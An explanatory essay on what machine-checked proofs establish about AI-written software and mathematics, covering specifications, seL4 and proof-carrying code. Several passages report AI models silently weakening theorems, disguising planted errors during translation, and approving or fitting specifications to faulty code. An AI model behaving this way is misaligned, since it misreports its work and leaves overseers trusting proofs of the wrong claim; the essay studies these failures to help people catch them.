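# Machine-checkable correctness versus human understanding of AI systems

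## What a proof of correctness shows, and what it is to understand a system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets its specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody thought to test. Engineers also write the proof in a formal language, so a computer can check it whether or not any person follows the argument. For decades they used the method mostly on small, critical systems, such as the arithmetic circuits of processors and seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and access). AI systems now write both software and proofs, and many more people may soon receive proofs they cannot read.

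Suppose a hospital asks an AI for software to control its infusion pumps. The AI delivers a program and a proof that the program never exceeds the dose limit, and a computer confirms the proof. The program is long and oddly built, the proof is many times longer, and nobody at the hospital can follow either. The hospital still has to decide whether to connect the pumps to patients. One colleague might think the proof is enough, while another might refuse any machine that no one understands. Who has the better case depends on what the proof establishes and what sort of understanding is missing.

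### Correctness as a formula

A program P takes an input x and returns an output P(x). Its specification has two parts. The precondition, Pre(x), is true of the inputs that the program has to handle. The postcondition, Post(x, y), is true when y is an acceptable output for x. The program is correct, relative to this specification, if

> for every input x satisfying Pre(x), Post(x, P(x)) holds.

The formula assumes that the program finishes and returns an output. For software that runs indefinitely, such as an operating system, engineers replace the single output with the whole sequence of states the machine passes through, but the claim has the same form. The proof does not cover inputs outside the precondition or qualities that the postcondition leaves out, such as speed.

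Galois' *First Example*, a tutorial for a verification tool, applies this to the small task of counting the 1s in the binary form of a 32-bit integer. The precondition is that x is a whole number from 0 to 2^32 − 1. The postcondition is that the output equals the number of 1s, so that 3 (binary 11) gives 2 and 8 (binary 1000) gives 1. The tutorial expresses the postcondition as a slow program that looks at the bits one at a time, then uses the tool to prove that a much faster program always returns the same answer. It also includes a sabotaged version that is wrong only for the input 3,735,928,559. A test on 100,000 uniformly random inputs has about one chance in 43,000 of hitting that number. The verification tool finds it without any hint and prints it as a counterexample.

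For larger proofs people use a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle for writing proofs and checking them mechanically. The user enters definitions, then the theorem, then the steps of the argument, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious. The software's proof checker compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and accepts the proof only if every step conforms. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of a verified compiler, the user needs to trust only the specification and the proof checker, and can ignore who or what wrote the proof. The user must also trust a few other things, including the hardware. Specialists call everything that must be trusted the trusted base.

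### Four things a person may understand

People who say they understand a system may mean quite different things, and a checked proof bears on each meaning differently.

They may know what the proved statement means. For the pump, the statement might be that the dose delivered in any one hour stays below a limit stored in the settings. To understand this, they need to know what the formal symbols for "dose", "hour" and "limit" stand for, but they don't need to know anything about the code.

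Why a proof works can be hard to understand even when the theorem is easy to state. A child can grasp the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to 1,936 configurations and having a computer work through them. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) describe this as one of the first cases where verification and understanding began to separate. Their later examples are more extreme. In 2016 a computer search showed that the positive whole numbers cannot be split into two groups so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². The resulting certificate takes up about 200 terabytes, and a computing cluster needs about two days to replay it.

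An engineer may know a system's mechanism, meaning how its parts combine to produce the output. An engineer with this knowledge can often predict what a modification will do, or how the system will behave on an input the specification does not cover.

Finally, they may know what the system is for. A nurse may understand better than any programmer that the pump should keep a patient out of pain without stopping the patient's breathing, and that a limit that suits an adult can kill a child. This knowledge lets someone judge whether the proved statement was worth proving. The proof checker does not test whether the specification is adequate, meaning that it captures what people wanted, so that meeting it is enough.

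Once a proof has been checked, the hospital doesn't have to follow it, but people still need to know what the proved statement means and what the pump is for. Researchers disagree about whether a checked proof can also replace knowledge of the mechanism, but correctness and that knowledge can each exist without the other, as two very short programs show.

### A correct routine that its verifiers could not explain

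The fastest ways of counting the 1s in a binary number do not look like counting. *Bit Twiddling Hacks* (Anderson, 1997) recommends a routine for 32-bit integers that has three lines and twelve operations. It shifts the number, masks it with constants such as 0x55555555, subtracts, adds, multiplies by 0x1010101 and shifts again. In *Bit-Blasting ACL2 Theorems*, Swords and Davis (2011) proved the routine correct for every 32-bit input in 0.09 seconds. They worked on processor verification at the chip company Centaur Technology and remarked that they "don't even know why this algorithm works".

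Their tool, GL, replaces the 32 input bits with 32 unknowns, b0 to b31, and runs both Anderson's routine and a standard counting function, which serves as the specification, on these unknowns. Each output bit is then a logical formula in the unknowns. For instance, the lowest bit of the count is 1 exactly when an odd number of the inputs are 1. GL keeps the formulas in a standard form in which any two with the same meaning are written identically. The formulas from the two programs matched, so the programs agree on all 4,294,967,296 inputs. A reader can follow the whole proof without learning how the routine counts.

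Swords and Davis also tried running every input, which took 143 seconds. At that rate, the 64-bit version would take more than 19,000 years, but GL proved it in 0.18 seconds.

An explanation of the mechanism does exist, and it is not long. A pair of bits ab stands for the number 2a + b. Subtracting a leaves a + b, which is the number of 1s in the pair, and the routine's opening line carries out this subtraction on all the pairs at once. The next steps add neighbouring pairs and then neighbouring groups of four. With eight bits it goes like this:

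```
10 11 01 11    the input, in pairs
01 10 01 10    each pair holds its own count: 1, 2, 1, 2
0011 0011      each group of four holds its count: 3, 3
00000110       the whole byte holds its count: 6
```

In a 32-bit number this leaves four bytes, each holding its own count. The multiplication adds the four counts together in the top byte, and the last shift moves the total to the lowest byte so the program can return it.

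Swords and Davis did not need to know this to prove the property, or even to move to wider integers, since they could simply run the proof again. Whoever invented the routine presumably did need to know it. Swords and Davis's ignorance did show in their first model of the routine, which used ordinary multiplication with no limit on the size of the result, whereas the real routine discards everything beyond 32 bits. Test inputs such as 0, 1, 7 and 23 gave the right answers, because numbers that small never make the product exceed 32 bits. But the attempted proof failed, and GL returned three counterexamples, including 2,147,483,648, whose only 1 bit is in the top position.

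### A familiar program that was wrong

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Most students who learn it, usually early on, could explain it to a friend. Jon Bentley proved a version correct by hand and tested it in his 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program contained a bug. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, also had a bug, which went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

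The fault is in the line that computes the middle position, `mid = (low + high) / 2`. A 32-bit Java integer cannot exceed 2^31 − 1, which is 2,147,483,647. In a list of 1.5 billion entries numbered from 0, a search for an entry near the end starts with low = 0 and high = 1,499,999,999, so the middle is 749,999,999. The entry lies above that, so low becomes 750,000,000. Now low + high should be 2,249,999,999, but that exceeds the limit, so the sum wraps round by 2^32 to −2,044,967,297. Dividing by 2 gives −1,022,483,648. A list has no entry at a negative position, so the program stops with an error on its second look at the list. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the large sum and gives the right middle, 1,124,999,999.

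The bug can appear only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, and Bloch notes that such lists were inconceivable in the 1980s. Bentley had proved the postcondition for a program whose integers have no upper limit, but the integers on the real computer had one. A precondition restricting the list to fewer than 2^30 entries would have made the theorem true of the real program. Without that restriction, a proof over 32-bit arithmetic would have failed, much as the attempt by Swords and Davis did. In 2008 a reader pointed out that Bloch's suggested fix for the C language relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee.

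It is fair to say that these programmers did not really understand binary search, because they had overlooked how the machine adds. But hardly anyone meets that standard for any program, and people who fall short of it cannot tell by introspection. Bloch concluded that a program has to be tested as well as proved, though he added that certainty would require testing every input, which is seldom feasible. For small fixed-size functions like bit counting, tools such as GL now give that certainty without running the cases, as long as the model of the machine is right.

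### Trained networks and interpretability

People wrote both of those programs and could have explained them. A trained network is also a program, but nobody wrote its important part, the stored numbers called weights. The code is short and repetitive. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes everything to the next layer, which does the same. A large language model has billions of weights or more. Engineers start them at random values, then repeatedly run the network on examples, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. Anyone with the file can print the weights and follow the arithmetic of a single run, but this doesn't explain why these particular numbers produce the network's behaviour.

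Interpretability research tries to supply that account in human terms. Researchers record the values inside a network as it runs and look for patterns that match something a person can name, such as a language, a face or a carried digit in a sum. They then alter those values to test whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. In bit counting, for example, someone who had only Anderson's constants and noticed over many runs that each pair of bits ends up holding the count of its own 1s would have made an interpretability finding. Such a finding concerns the mechanism and usually rests on the inputs the researchers tried. It can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to specify. A proof covers every input that meets its precondition, but only for the property that somebody chose to state.

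### Why the question has become practical

When people wrote the software and the proofs, somebody had usually understood each of them at least once. According to the AI company Anthropic, the share of projects on GitHub, the main public code host, that show activity by AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Proofs have grown even faster. In 2026 Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in 11 days. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes 180 million lines of proofs covering security properties of 123 software libraries, which would take the same reader 17 years.

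The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that the AI's mistakes do no harm, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. This is a good argument about invalid proofs, but the checker would still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that AI models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Such a change would be easier to spot in Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries. The statement about the infusion pump would be new, and somebody would have to read it to check that it is the right one.

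AI systems may also come to design their own successors. A successor might be another trained network, whose mechanism would start out unexplained, as with present networks. It might instead be explicit code, with named parts that engineers could prove correct one at a time. Explicit code may well be easier to understand than a trained network, but even a short program can be hard to understand. Two professional verifiers could not say why Anderson's three-line routine worked.

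## Writing the specification and testing that it says what was meant

Before anyone can prove that the pump software respects the dose limit, somebody has to define "dose", "limit" and "respects" in a formal language. This is easy to get wrong, even for a task everybody understands, such as sorting a list of numbers.

### A specification for sorting

Let x be the list that goes in and y the list that comes out. The obvious postcondition is that y is in order:

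> for all positions i < j in y, y[i] ≤ y[j].

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The postcondition is too weak, meaning that it allows outputs nobody wanted. One might repair it by adding that every value in x also appears in y, and the other way round. But then a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose an entry. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, so each value must occur equally often in both:

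> for every value v, count(v, y) = count(v, x).

For any list of numbers, the only y that satisfies both conditions is the sorted list. But if the entries are patient records sorted by surname, two patients called Jones may appear in either order, and that order might matter to the hospital.

Preconditions can be wrong too. Suppose the author wants to handle only lists without repeats and writes "for all positions i and j, x[i] ≠ x[j]", forgetting to add that i and j must be different. When i = j, this requires an entry to differ from itself, so only the empty list meets the precondition. A program that returns every list unchanged is then provably correct, because the proof doesn't have to cover any other list. Specialists call a specification vacuous if no input satisfies its precondition or every output satisfies its postcondition. This one is vacuous for practical purposes, but an automatic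 search for preconditions that are always false would miss it because the empty list satisfies it.

Even the correct postcondition does not limit time, memory use or data leakage. A program could satisfy it by trying every possible order of the list until it found a sorted one. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so at a billion orders a second the program could run for 77 years. Another program might sort quickly but use a huge amount of memory, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. Adding a clause to the postcondition would not help, because Post(x, y) covers only the input and the output. Whoever writes the specification would first need a mathematical model of the machine that includes steps, storage and messages. Requirements about harm to people, or about what is in front of a camera, would also need a model of the world outside the machine.

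### Full behaviour, one safety property, or a simpler program

Authors can specify a single safety property, such as "the program never crashes", instead of everything a program does. This is the easiest kind of claim to read. Much the same sentence applies to nearly any program, so a reader who has understood it once can use it again, and the security proofs for 123 libraries that Smith described depend on this. But a program can satisfy a safety property and still be wrong, as the sorting program that returns an empty list does by never crashing.

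Some safety properties are particular to one system. The Monad blockchain's network agrees on the order of transactions before running them, using account balances that are a few blocks out of date. A customer might have spent the money in the meantime and be unable to pay the transaction fee, which would halt the chain. Category Labs, which works on Monad, therefore proved, about a model of the design, that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee when it runs. Anyone can read this property in a few seconds, but a network that accepted no transactions would satisfy it, just as a pump that never delivers anything would satisfy the hospital's dose limit. Category Labs ran into a milder version of this problem when an internal review found that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. The team wrote that, in hindsight, it would have avoided this by also proving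 that the system cancels a transaction only when a later fee is at risk.

A specification of full functional behaviour defines what the output has to be. This takes two lines for sorting but can take years of expert work for a large system, as it did for the operating-system kernel seL4. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes seL4 as about 8,700 lines of C with a proof that the code behaves exactly as specified. To know what that proof establishes, a person has to read the specification and every definition it uses.

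The remaining option is to prove the program equivalent to a simpler one, as Swords and Davis did for bit counting. The reader can then read and run the specification as ordinary code. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, verified cryptographic routines this way. Where a Lean library already defined the mathematical operation, they proved that the routine's output equals the library's definition. For simpler routines they wrote a plain mathematical function by hand and listed the conditions on the inputs. Specifications that rely on the library are quick to read for people who already trust it, but everyone else has to read the library's definition as well. Any oddity in the simpler program also becomes part of the requirement. If the hospital's reference program happened to put the older Jones first, a faster program that put the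 younger Jones first would fail verification, even if nobody cared about the order.

### Formal statements that miss their target

In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask when someone says that a computer has checked a theorem. Three concern the code and the checking, and the other is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. His example of a mismatch is a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error, and nobody could prove the statement anyway.

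That last safeguard works only when the mistake makes the statement too strong, because then the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason. A mistake that makes the statement too weak usually makes the proof easier, so nobody has a reason to check the statement.

Checking a statement by reading it gets harder as it depends on more definitions. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as the primes are of whole numbers, and a theorem lists them all as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of this theorem. The file with the theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the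 sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

A valid proof of the classification of finite simple groups is decent evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described another group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But if one of the families were defined too broadly and included groups that do not belong in it, every simple group would still be on the list, so only reading or testing the definitions would reveal the mistake.

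Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the theorem people think it is. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code never states the paper's main result. One of the papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main result.

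People can also disagree about a statement that everybody has read. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether they can "blow up", meaning the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof relies on a contrived external force. Charles Fefferman's official problem statement from 2000 explicitly allows such a force, so the proof solves the problem as written. Most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force, and three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the forced version for years, replied that every known fluid is under some external force. Still, one of the most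 closely read problem statements in mathematics allowed a solution that many of its readers consider irrelevant. A hospital's specification will get far less scrutiny.

### When the readable proof and the formal proof differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a prose paper and as a Lean proof, which it described as a formalization of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they do not match. At one point, OpenAI's paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper bounds the effect of pressure in a certain region, and the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

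Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they object that checking the Lean proof does not check the paper. They do not say that the paper's proof is wrong. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

They trace the mismatch to the way AI systems produce such proofs. The AI drafts a Lean proof with the prose as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the result proves the theorem, so a version that departs from the prose still counts as a success. To show this, they asked ChatGPT to put into Lean a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The wrong proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT instead returned a correct proof with the right factors.

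This matters to someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it is true, since the weaker lemmas were evidently enough to prove it. The hospital could have the same problem if the AI gave a plain-English explanation with its proof, because the proof checker would confirm the proof but not the explanation.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook with an endless, computer-generated list of polynomials, numbered by e. For some chosen e, the book defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

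> p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then n_e does not exist, r is undefined, and the remark means nothing. A faithful translator ought to refuse to translate it, so the translator has to know whether n_e exists. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has whole-number solutions. The question about n_e is harder still. When k is at least 9, no program could answer it for every e, even with help from a device that could tell whether any given program will ever finish. A stronger version of the result puts faithful translation in general arbitrarily high in the standard hierarchy of problems that no program can solve.

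The theorem rules out a single translator that is right about every possible text. It does not imply that any particular text is hard to translate, and a dose limit is unlikely to contain an undecidable equation. The theorem is also consistent with a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell", or that writes "provided n_e exists" into the formal statement. We can therefore infer little from it about how good a careful translator could be.

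The example does show a practical trap in Lean, which requires every expression to have a value. Its library therefore sets the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers to 0. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so n_e does not exist. Lean still gives n_e = 0 and r = 1, and accepts the remark. Lean also treats any number divided by zero as zero. If the pump's specification required dose divided by time to stay below a limit, any dose would pass when the recorded time was zero.

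### Ways to test a specification

The easiest test is to prove statements that should follow from the specification. The specification for sorting, for example, should imply that y is as long as x and that y's first entry is the smallest. An author who had asked only for the same values to appear in both lists could not prove the claim about length, because 1, 3 contains the same values as 3, 1, 3 but is shorter. Another useful test is to prove that some ordinary input satisfies the precondition. The author who forgot to require that i and j be different would discover the mistake by trying the list 1, 2.

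The writer of a specification can also test it on cases with known answers. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used four kinds of case, which they illustrate with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. Positions start from 0, and −1 means "not found".

| Case | List | Number sought | Output | Right verdict | Faulty specification that it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
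| Valid input | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | 20 | – | Accept | Requires every entry to be larger than the one before |
| Invalid input | 3, 2, 3 | 2 | – | Reject | Never requires the list to be sorted |
| Right output | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | 24 | −1 | Accept | Leaves out the "not found" answer |
| Wrong output | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | 20 | 3 | Reject | Allows any position that holds 20 |

Wrong outputs that make good tests are hard to invent. Agarwal and colleagues took many of theirs from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where competitors devise inputs to break one another's programs. Specifications written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were judged correct for 77% of problems when tested only on cases they should accept, but for 58% when the researchers added cases they should reject. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a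 smaller scale. In a manual comparison of AI-written specifications for 110 programs, four still had a precondition that was too weak or a postcondition that was too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after the researchers added tests that were meant to fail.

The same idea works with whole programs. An author can write a sorting program that always returns an empty list and run the verifier on it. If the verifier proves the program correct, the author has reason to suspect that the specification is too weak.

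Another test is to have two people write the specification separately and then try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with AI-written specifications for Rust programs, comparing each with a reference specification. One program had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The AI's postcondition required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the answer [9] would pass. The program verified against this postcondition, so only the comparison revealed the problem.

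When two versions of a specification disagree, either could be wrong. Wang, Jiang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 reference specifications in their study as suspicious and judged 36 of those probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against the original were equivalent to the corrected version.

Two versions can also agree because both contain the same mistake. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI write each postcondition in two forms, one for proofs and one that a computer could run on test cases. They tried to prove the two forms equivalent for 3,037 programming problems, and this exposed errors in 31, all of which had passed the test cases and a review by AI judges. But experts who read 300 of the problems found nine errors that the two forms shared. The same model had written both forms, so they were hardly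 independent.

An AI can also search for counterexamples, and it seems to do this better when asked directly. Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the formal specification of a function that contained a known bug. The model produced a bogus proof when asked to sketch a correctness proof, but found the bug when asked to look for a counterexample. According to Category Labs, models sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, yet find a counterexample immediately on request. The hospital could likewise ask an AI for the most useless or dangerous pump that would still satisfy the specification.

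### How often AI-written specifications are wrong, and who notices

Published error rates vary widely with the task and the strictness of the test. In the May 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues, the best model wrote a correct specification for 77.8% of 581 contest problems, two other leading models did so for 51% and 58%, and open-weight models for 22% to 26%. These models are now out of date. The failures did not come mainly from misunderstanding the problem. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification, it could still write a correct program for 153.

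Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained a fairly small open model to write specifications, rewarding it when its specifications gave the right verdict on test cases. Its success rate within four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%, higher than that of any leading model they compared it with. Test cases and AI judges determined what counted as a success, so some specifications that passed may contain errors of the kind their experts found by reading.

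The results look worse for specifications that come with an already verified program, which is what the hospital would receive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues studied 13,716 AI-written files. Of those the verifier had accepted, only 42.3% passed a check for vacuity, a set of test cases and a comparison with the reference specification. This figure is probably too low, because the comparison also flagged specifications that the verifier couldn't prove equivalent to the reference, even if they were. The test cases alone rejected 23.6%.

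Completely vacuous specifications seem to be rare. *Re:Form* (2025) classified 115 failures by a model trained to write verified programs and found 60 weak specifications but only four trivial ones. A check for always-false preconditions and always-true postconditions is easy to automate and worth running, but it will miss most bad specifications.

A different problem appears when the AI can see a program that is already wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a specification, giving them a requirement in English and a C program that did not meet it, without mentioning the fault. A faithful specification would make verification fail. Working without extended reasoning, each model wrote one for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. Most of the other attempts were unusable or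 failed verification for some other reason. The dangerous cases were the 33 to 83 per model in which the faulty program passed. In more than half of these, the specification described what the program did instead of what was required.

Having the AI work out the requirement before it looks at the code made little difference when Wang, Chen and colleagues tried it. The total number of faithful specifications across the three models rose from 676 to 680, out of a possible 2,709. Several rounds of feedback raised it to 799.

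A related problem arises when AI systems translate mathematical arguments. Cornish and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, planted errors in correct reasoning steps to see whether AI translators would preserve them. Tolmach and Klaus cite the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural-number power of 3 equals 5, so the assumption that 3^x = 5 can never hold, and the false conclusion becomes provable. All the specially trained translators often repaired or disguised errors this way, and those that were best at translating correct steps did it most. General-purpose models did it less. A translator like this could hide the contradiction that the hospital needs to find in its requirements.

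AI reviewers miss many of these faults. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that their tests had shown to be wrong, and it approved 49 of them. Bastounis and colleagues describe a larger failure. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, about 500,000 lines, with other AIs doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon began reading the results. Meta had reported that 56% of one book's target statements were formalized, but the user who read them could not find an accurate one.

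Human experts seem to do much better when they read the specification. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had experts review 300 problems. Reading exposed errors in 21, and attempts to prove the programs correct turned up only one more. But these were short contest problems with clear descriptions, and the reviewers knew Lean. It is not clear that anyone has read the definitions for the classification of finite simple groups.

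A nurse is unlikely to read Lean, and a Lean expert may know little about dosing, but both can use concrete cases like those in the table. The expert can compute whether the specification allows a given dose for a given patient, and the nurse can say whether it should be allowed.

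## Getting the proof: from hand-written to AI-written

Once the hospital has a specification, it needs a proof that the pump software meets it. Finding a proof can take experts years, but a computer can routinely check a finished one, so the hospital can have the supplier write the proof. George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how to do this in 1996, when the suppliers were human programmers.

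### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating-system kernel to be able to accept small programs from strangers. One such program is a packet filter, which an application installs to examine each packet of data arriving from the network and pick out the ones it needs. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty one could read private memory there or crash the whole computer. Their solution was proof-carrying code, meaning code that comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. It works like this:

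1. The recipient publishes the policy, which states what the code may assume when it starts and which memory it may read or write.
2. A program called a verification-condition generator turns the code and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the code together with the proof.
4. The recipient runs its own copy of the generator on the code that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. If it does, the recipient can run the code without monitoring it.

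Suppose that, under the policy, a packet has n bytes, numbered 0 to n − 1, and n is at least 64. The filter may read byte i only if 0 ≤ i < n, and it may not write anything. The filter below looks for the first byte after a header of variable length. The header starts at byte 14, and the last four bits of that byte give the header's length in units of four bytes.

```
1  h := packet[14] mod 16
2  i := 14 + 4*h
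3  if i >= n then return 0
4  return packet[i]
```

The generator works backwards from the last line. Line 4 reads byte i, so it requires 0 ≤ i < n. The program gets past line 3 only when i < n, so the requirement becomes "if i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n". Line 2 replaces i with 14 + 4h. Line 1 replaces h with b mod 16, where b is whatever byte 14 contains, and adds a requirement for its own read. The result is

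> for every n ≥ 64 and every byte b: 0 ≤ 14 < n, and if 14 + 4(b mod 16) < n, then 0 ≤ 14 + 4(b mod 16) < n.

This is easy to prove. Since n is at least 64, it is larger than 14. In the second part, the upper bound is already assumed, and the lower bound holds because b mod 16 is never negative.

If a supplier dropped line 3 to save time, the formula would require 14 + 4(b mod 16) < n for every packet. But when n is 64 and b mod 16 is 13, the filter would read byte 66, which is past the end of the packet. The formula is false, so the supplier cannot prove it.

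The recipient recomputes the formula in case the code has changed in transit. If somebody replaces `>=` with `>` in line 3, the new formula includes "if i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i = n, so the old proof no longer matches the formula. If somebody makes line 3 return 1 instead of 0, the formula stays the same and the proof still passes. The altered filter stays within its buffer, but it may now accept packets it should reject.

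The generator cannot work backwards through a loop that might repeat any number of times, so the supplier attaches an invariant, a statement that should be true at the start of every pass. The generator adds the requirements that the invariant holds on the first pass and that each pass preserves it. The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariant, because a wrong one produces a formula that nobody can prove.

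Necula and Lee wrote several filters by hand in assembly language. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than filters made safe by other methods, which have to keep checking as they run. In 1997 Necula applied the same method to assembly-language extensions of programs written in the language ML. Producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty, even for properties as simple as staying inside a buffer.

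### Taking the generator out of the trusted base

The recipient still has to trust the generator. If it omitted a requirement for some unusual kind of read, an unsafe filter could arrive with a valid proof. The generator can also be large. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), the computer scientist Andrew Appel pointed out that the one in a commercial system was about 23,000 lines of C.

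Appel's alternative was to define the processor itself in logic. The definition gives, for each instruction, how the registers and memory change. If an instruction would break the policy, the definition provides no next step, so the imaginary machine gets stuck. A state s of the machine is safe if

> every state that the machine can reach from s has a next step.

The supplier then proves that a state is safe whenever the filter is loaded and a packet of at least 64 bytes is waiting. Without line 3, the machine could reach a state whose next instruction reads byte 66 of a 64-byte packet, and it would get stuck there. The supplier may still use a generator to organise the work, but has to use the definition of the machine to justify everything the generator produces. The recipient needs to trust only that definition, the policy, the rules of logic, the proof checker and the real processor.

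However, the proofs become much longer, because they have to account for every register and memory address. This was a serious problem when people had to write them by hand or build special software to generate them. The length matters less when AI writes the proofs, and several of the AI projects described below prove theorems of this kind.

### seL4: what the team proved

A team at the Australian research organisation NICTA set out to prove much more than memory safety for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel contains only the functions that need full control of the computer, such as managing memory, switching between programs, passing messages and enforcing access rights. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. The team finished the main proof in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle.

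The team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification, about 4,900 lines long, gives the effect of every request a program can make and leaves many choices open. The executable specification, one level down, fixes the algorithms and data structures. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) explains that the team wrote this version in the programming language Haskell, so that developers could run it as a prototype, and then translated it into Isabelle. The lowest level is the C code.

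The difference shows in how the kernel chooses which thread (a single sequence of instructions in progress) to run next. The abstract specification allows it to pick any thread that is ready. The executable specification searches lists of threads in order of priority. The C code stores these lists as records in memory that point to one another.

To connect two levels, the team proved refinement, which means that everything the lower level can do is something the upper level allows. Let R(a, c) say that state a of the specification matches state c of the C program. The starting states match, and the main step is to prove that

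> if R(a, c) and the program can move from c to c′, then the specification can move from a to some a′ with R(a′, c′).

Repeating this step matches any run of the program, however long, with a run of the specification. If no run of the specification gives a thread memory it has no right to, no run of the C program does either. The proof also rules out crashes, buffer overflows and requests that never finish.

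This step fails for arbitrary states. If one of the thread lists had a broken link, the C code could jump to a meaningless address while the specification continued normally. The team therefore had to find about 150 invariants and prove that every operation preserves them. Some are as basic as "kernel objects never overlap in memory". Others require that a reference always points to an object of the right type, or that a list's forward and backward links agree.

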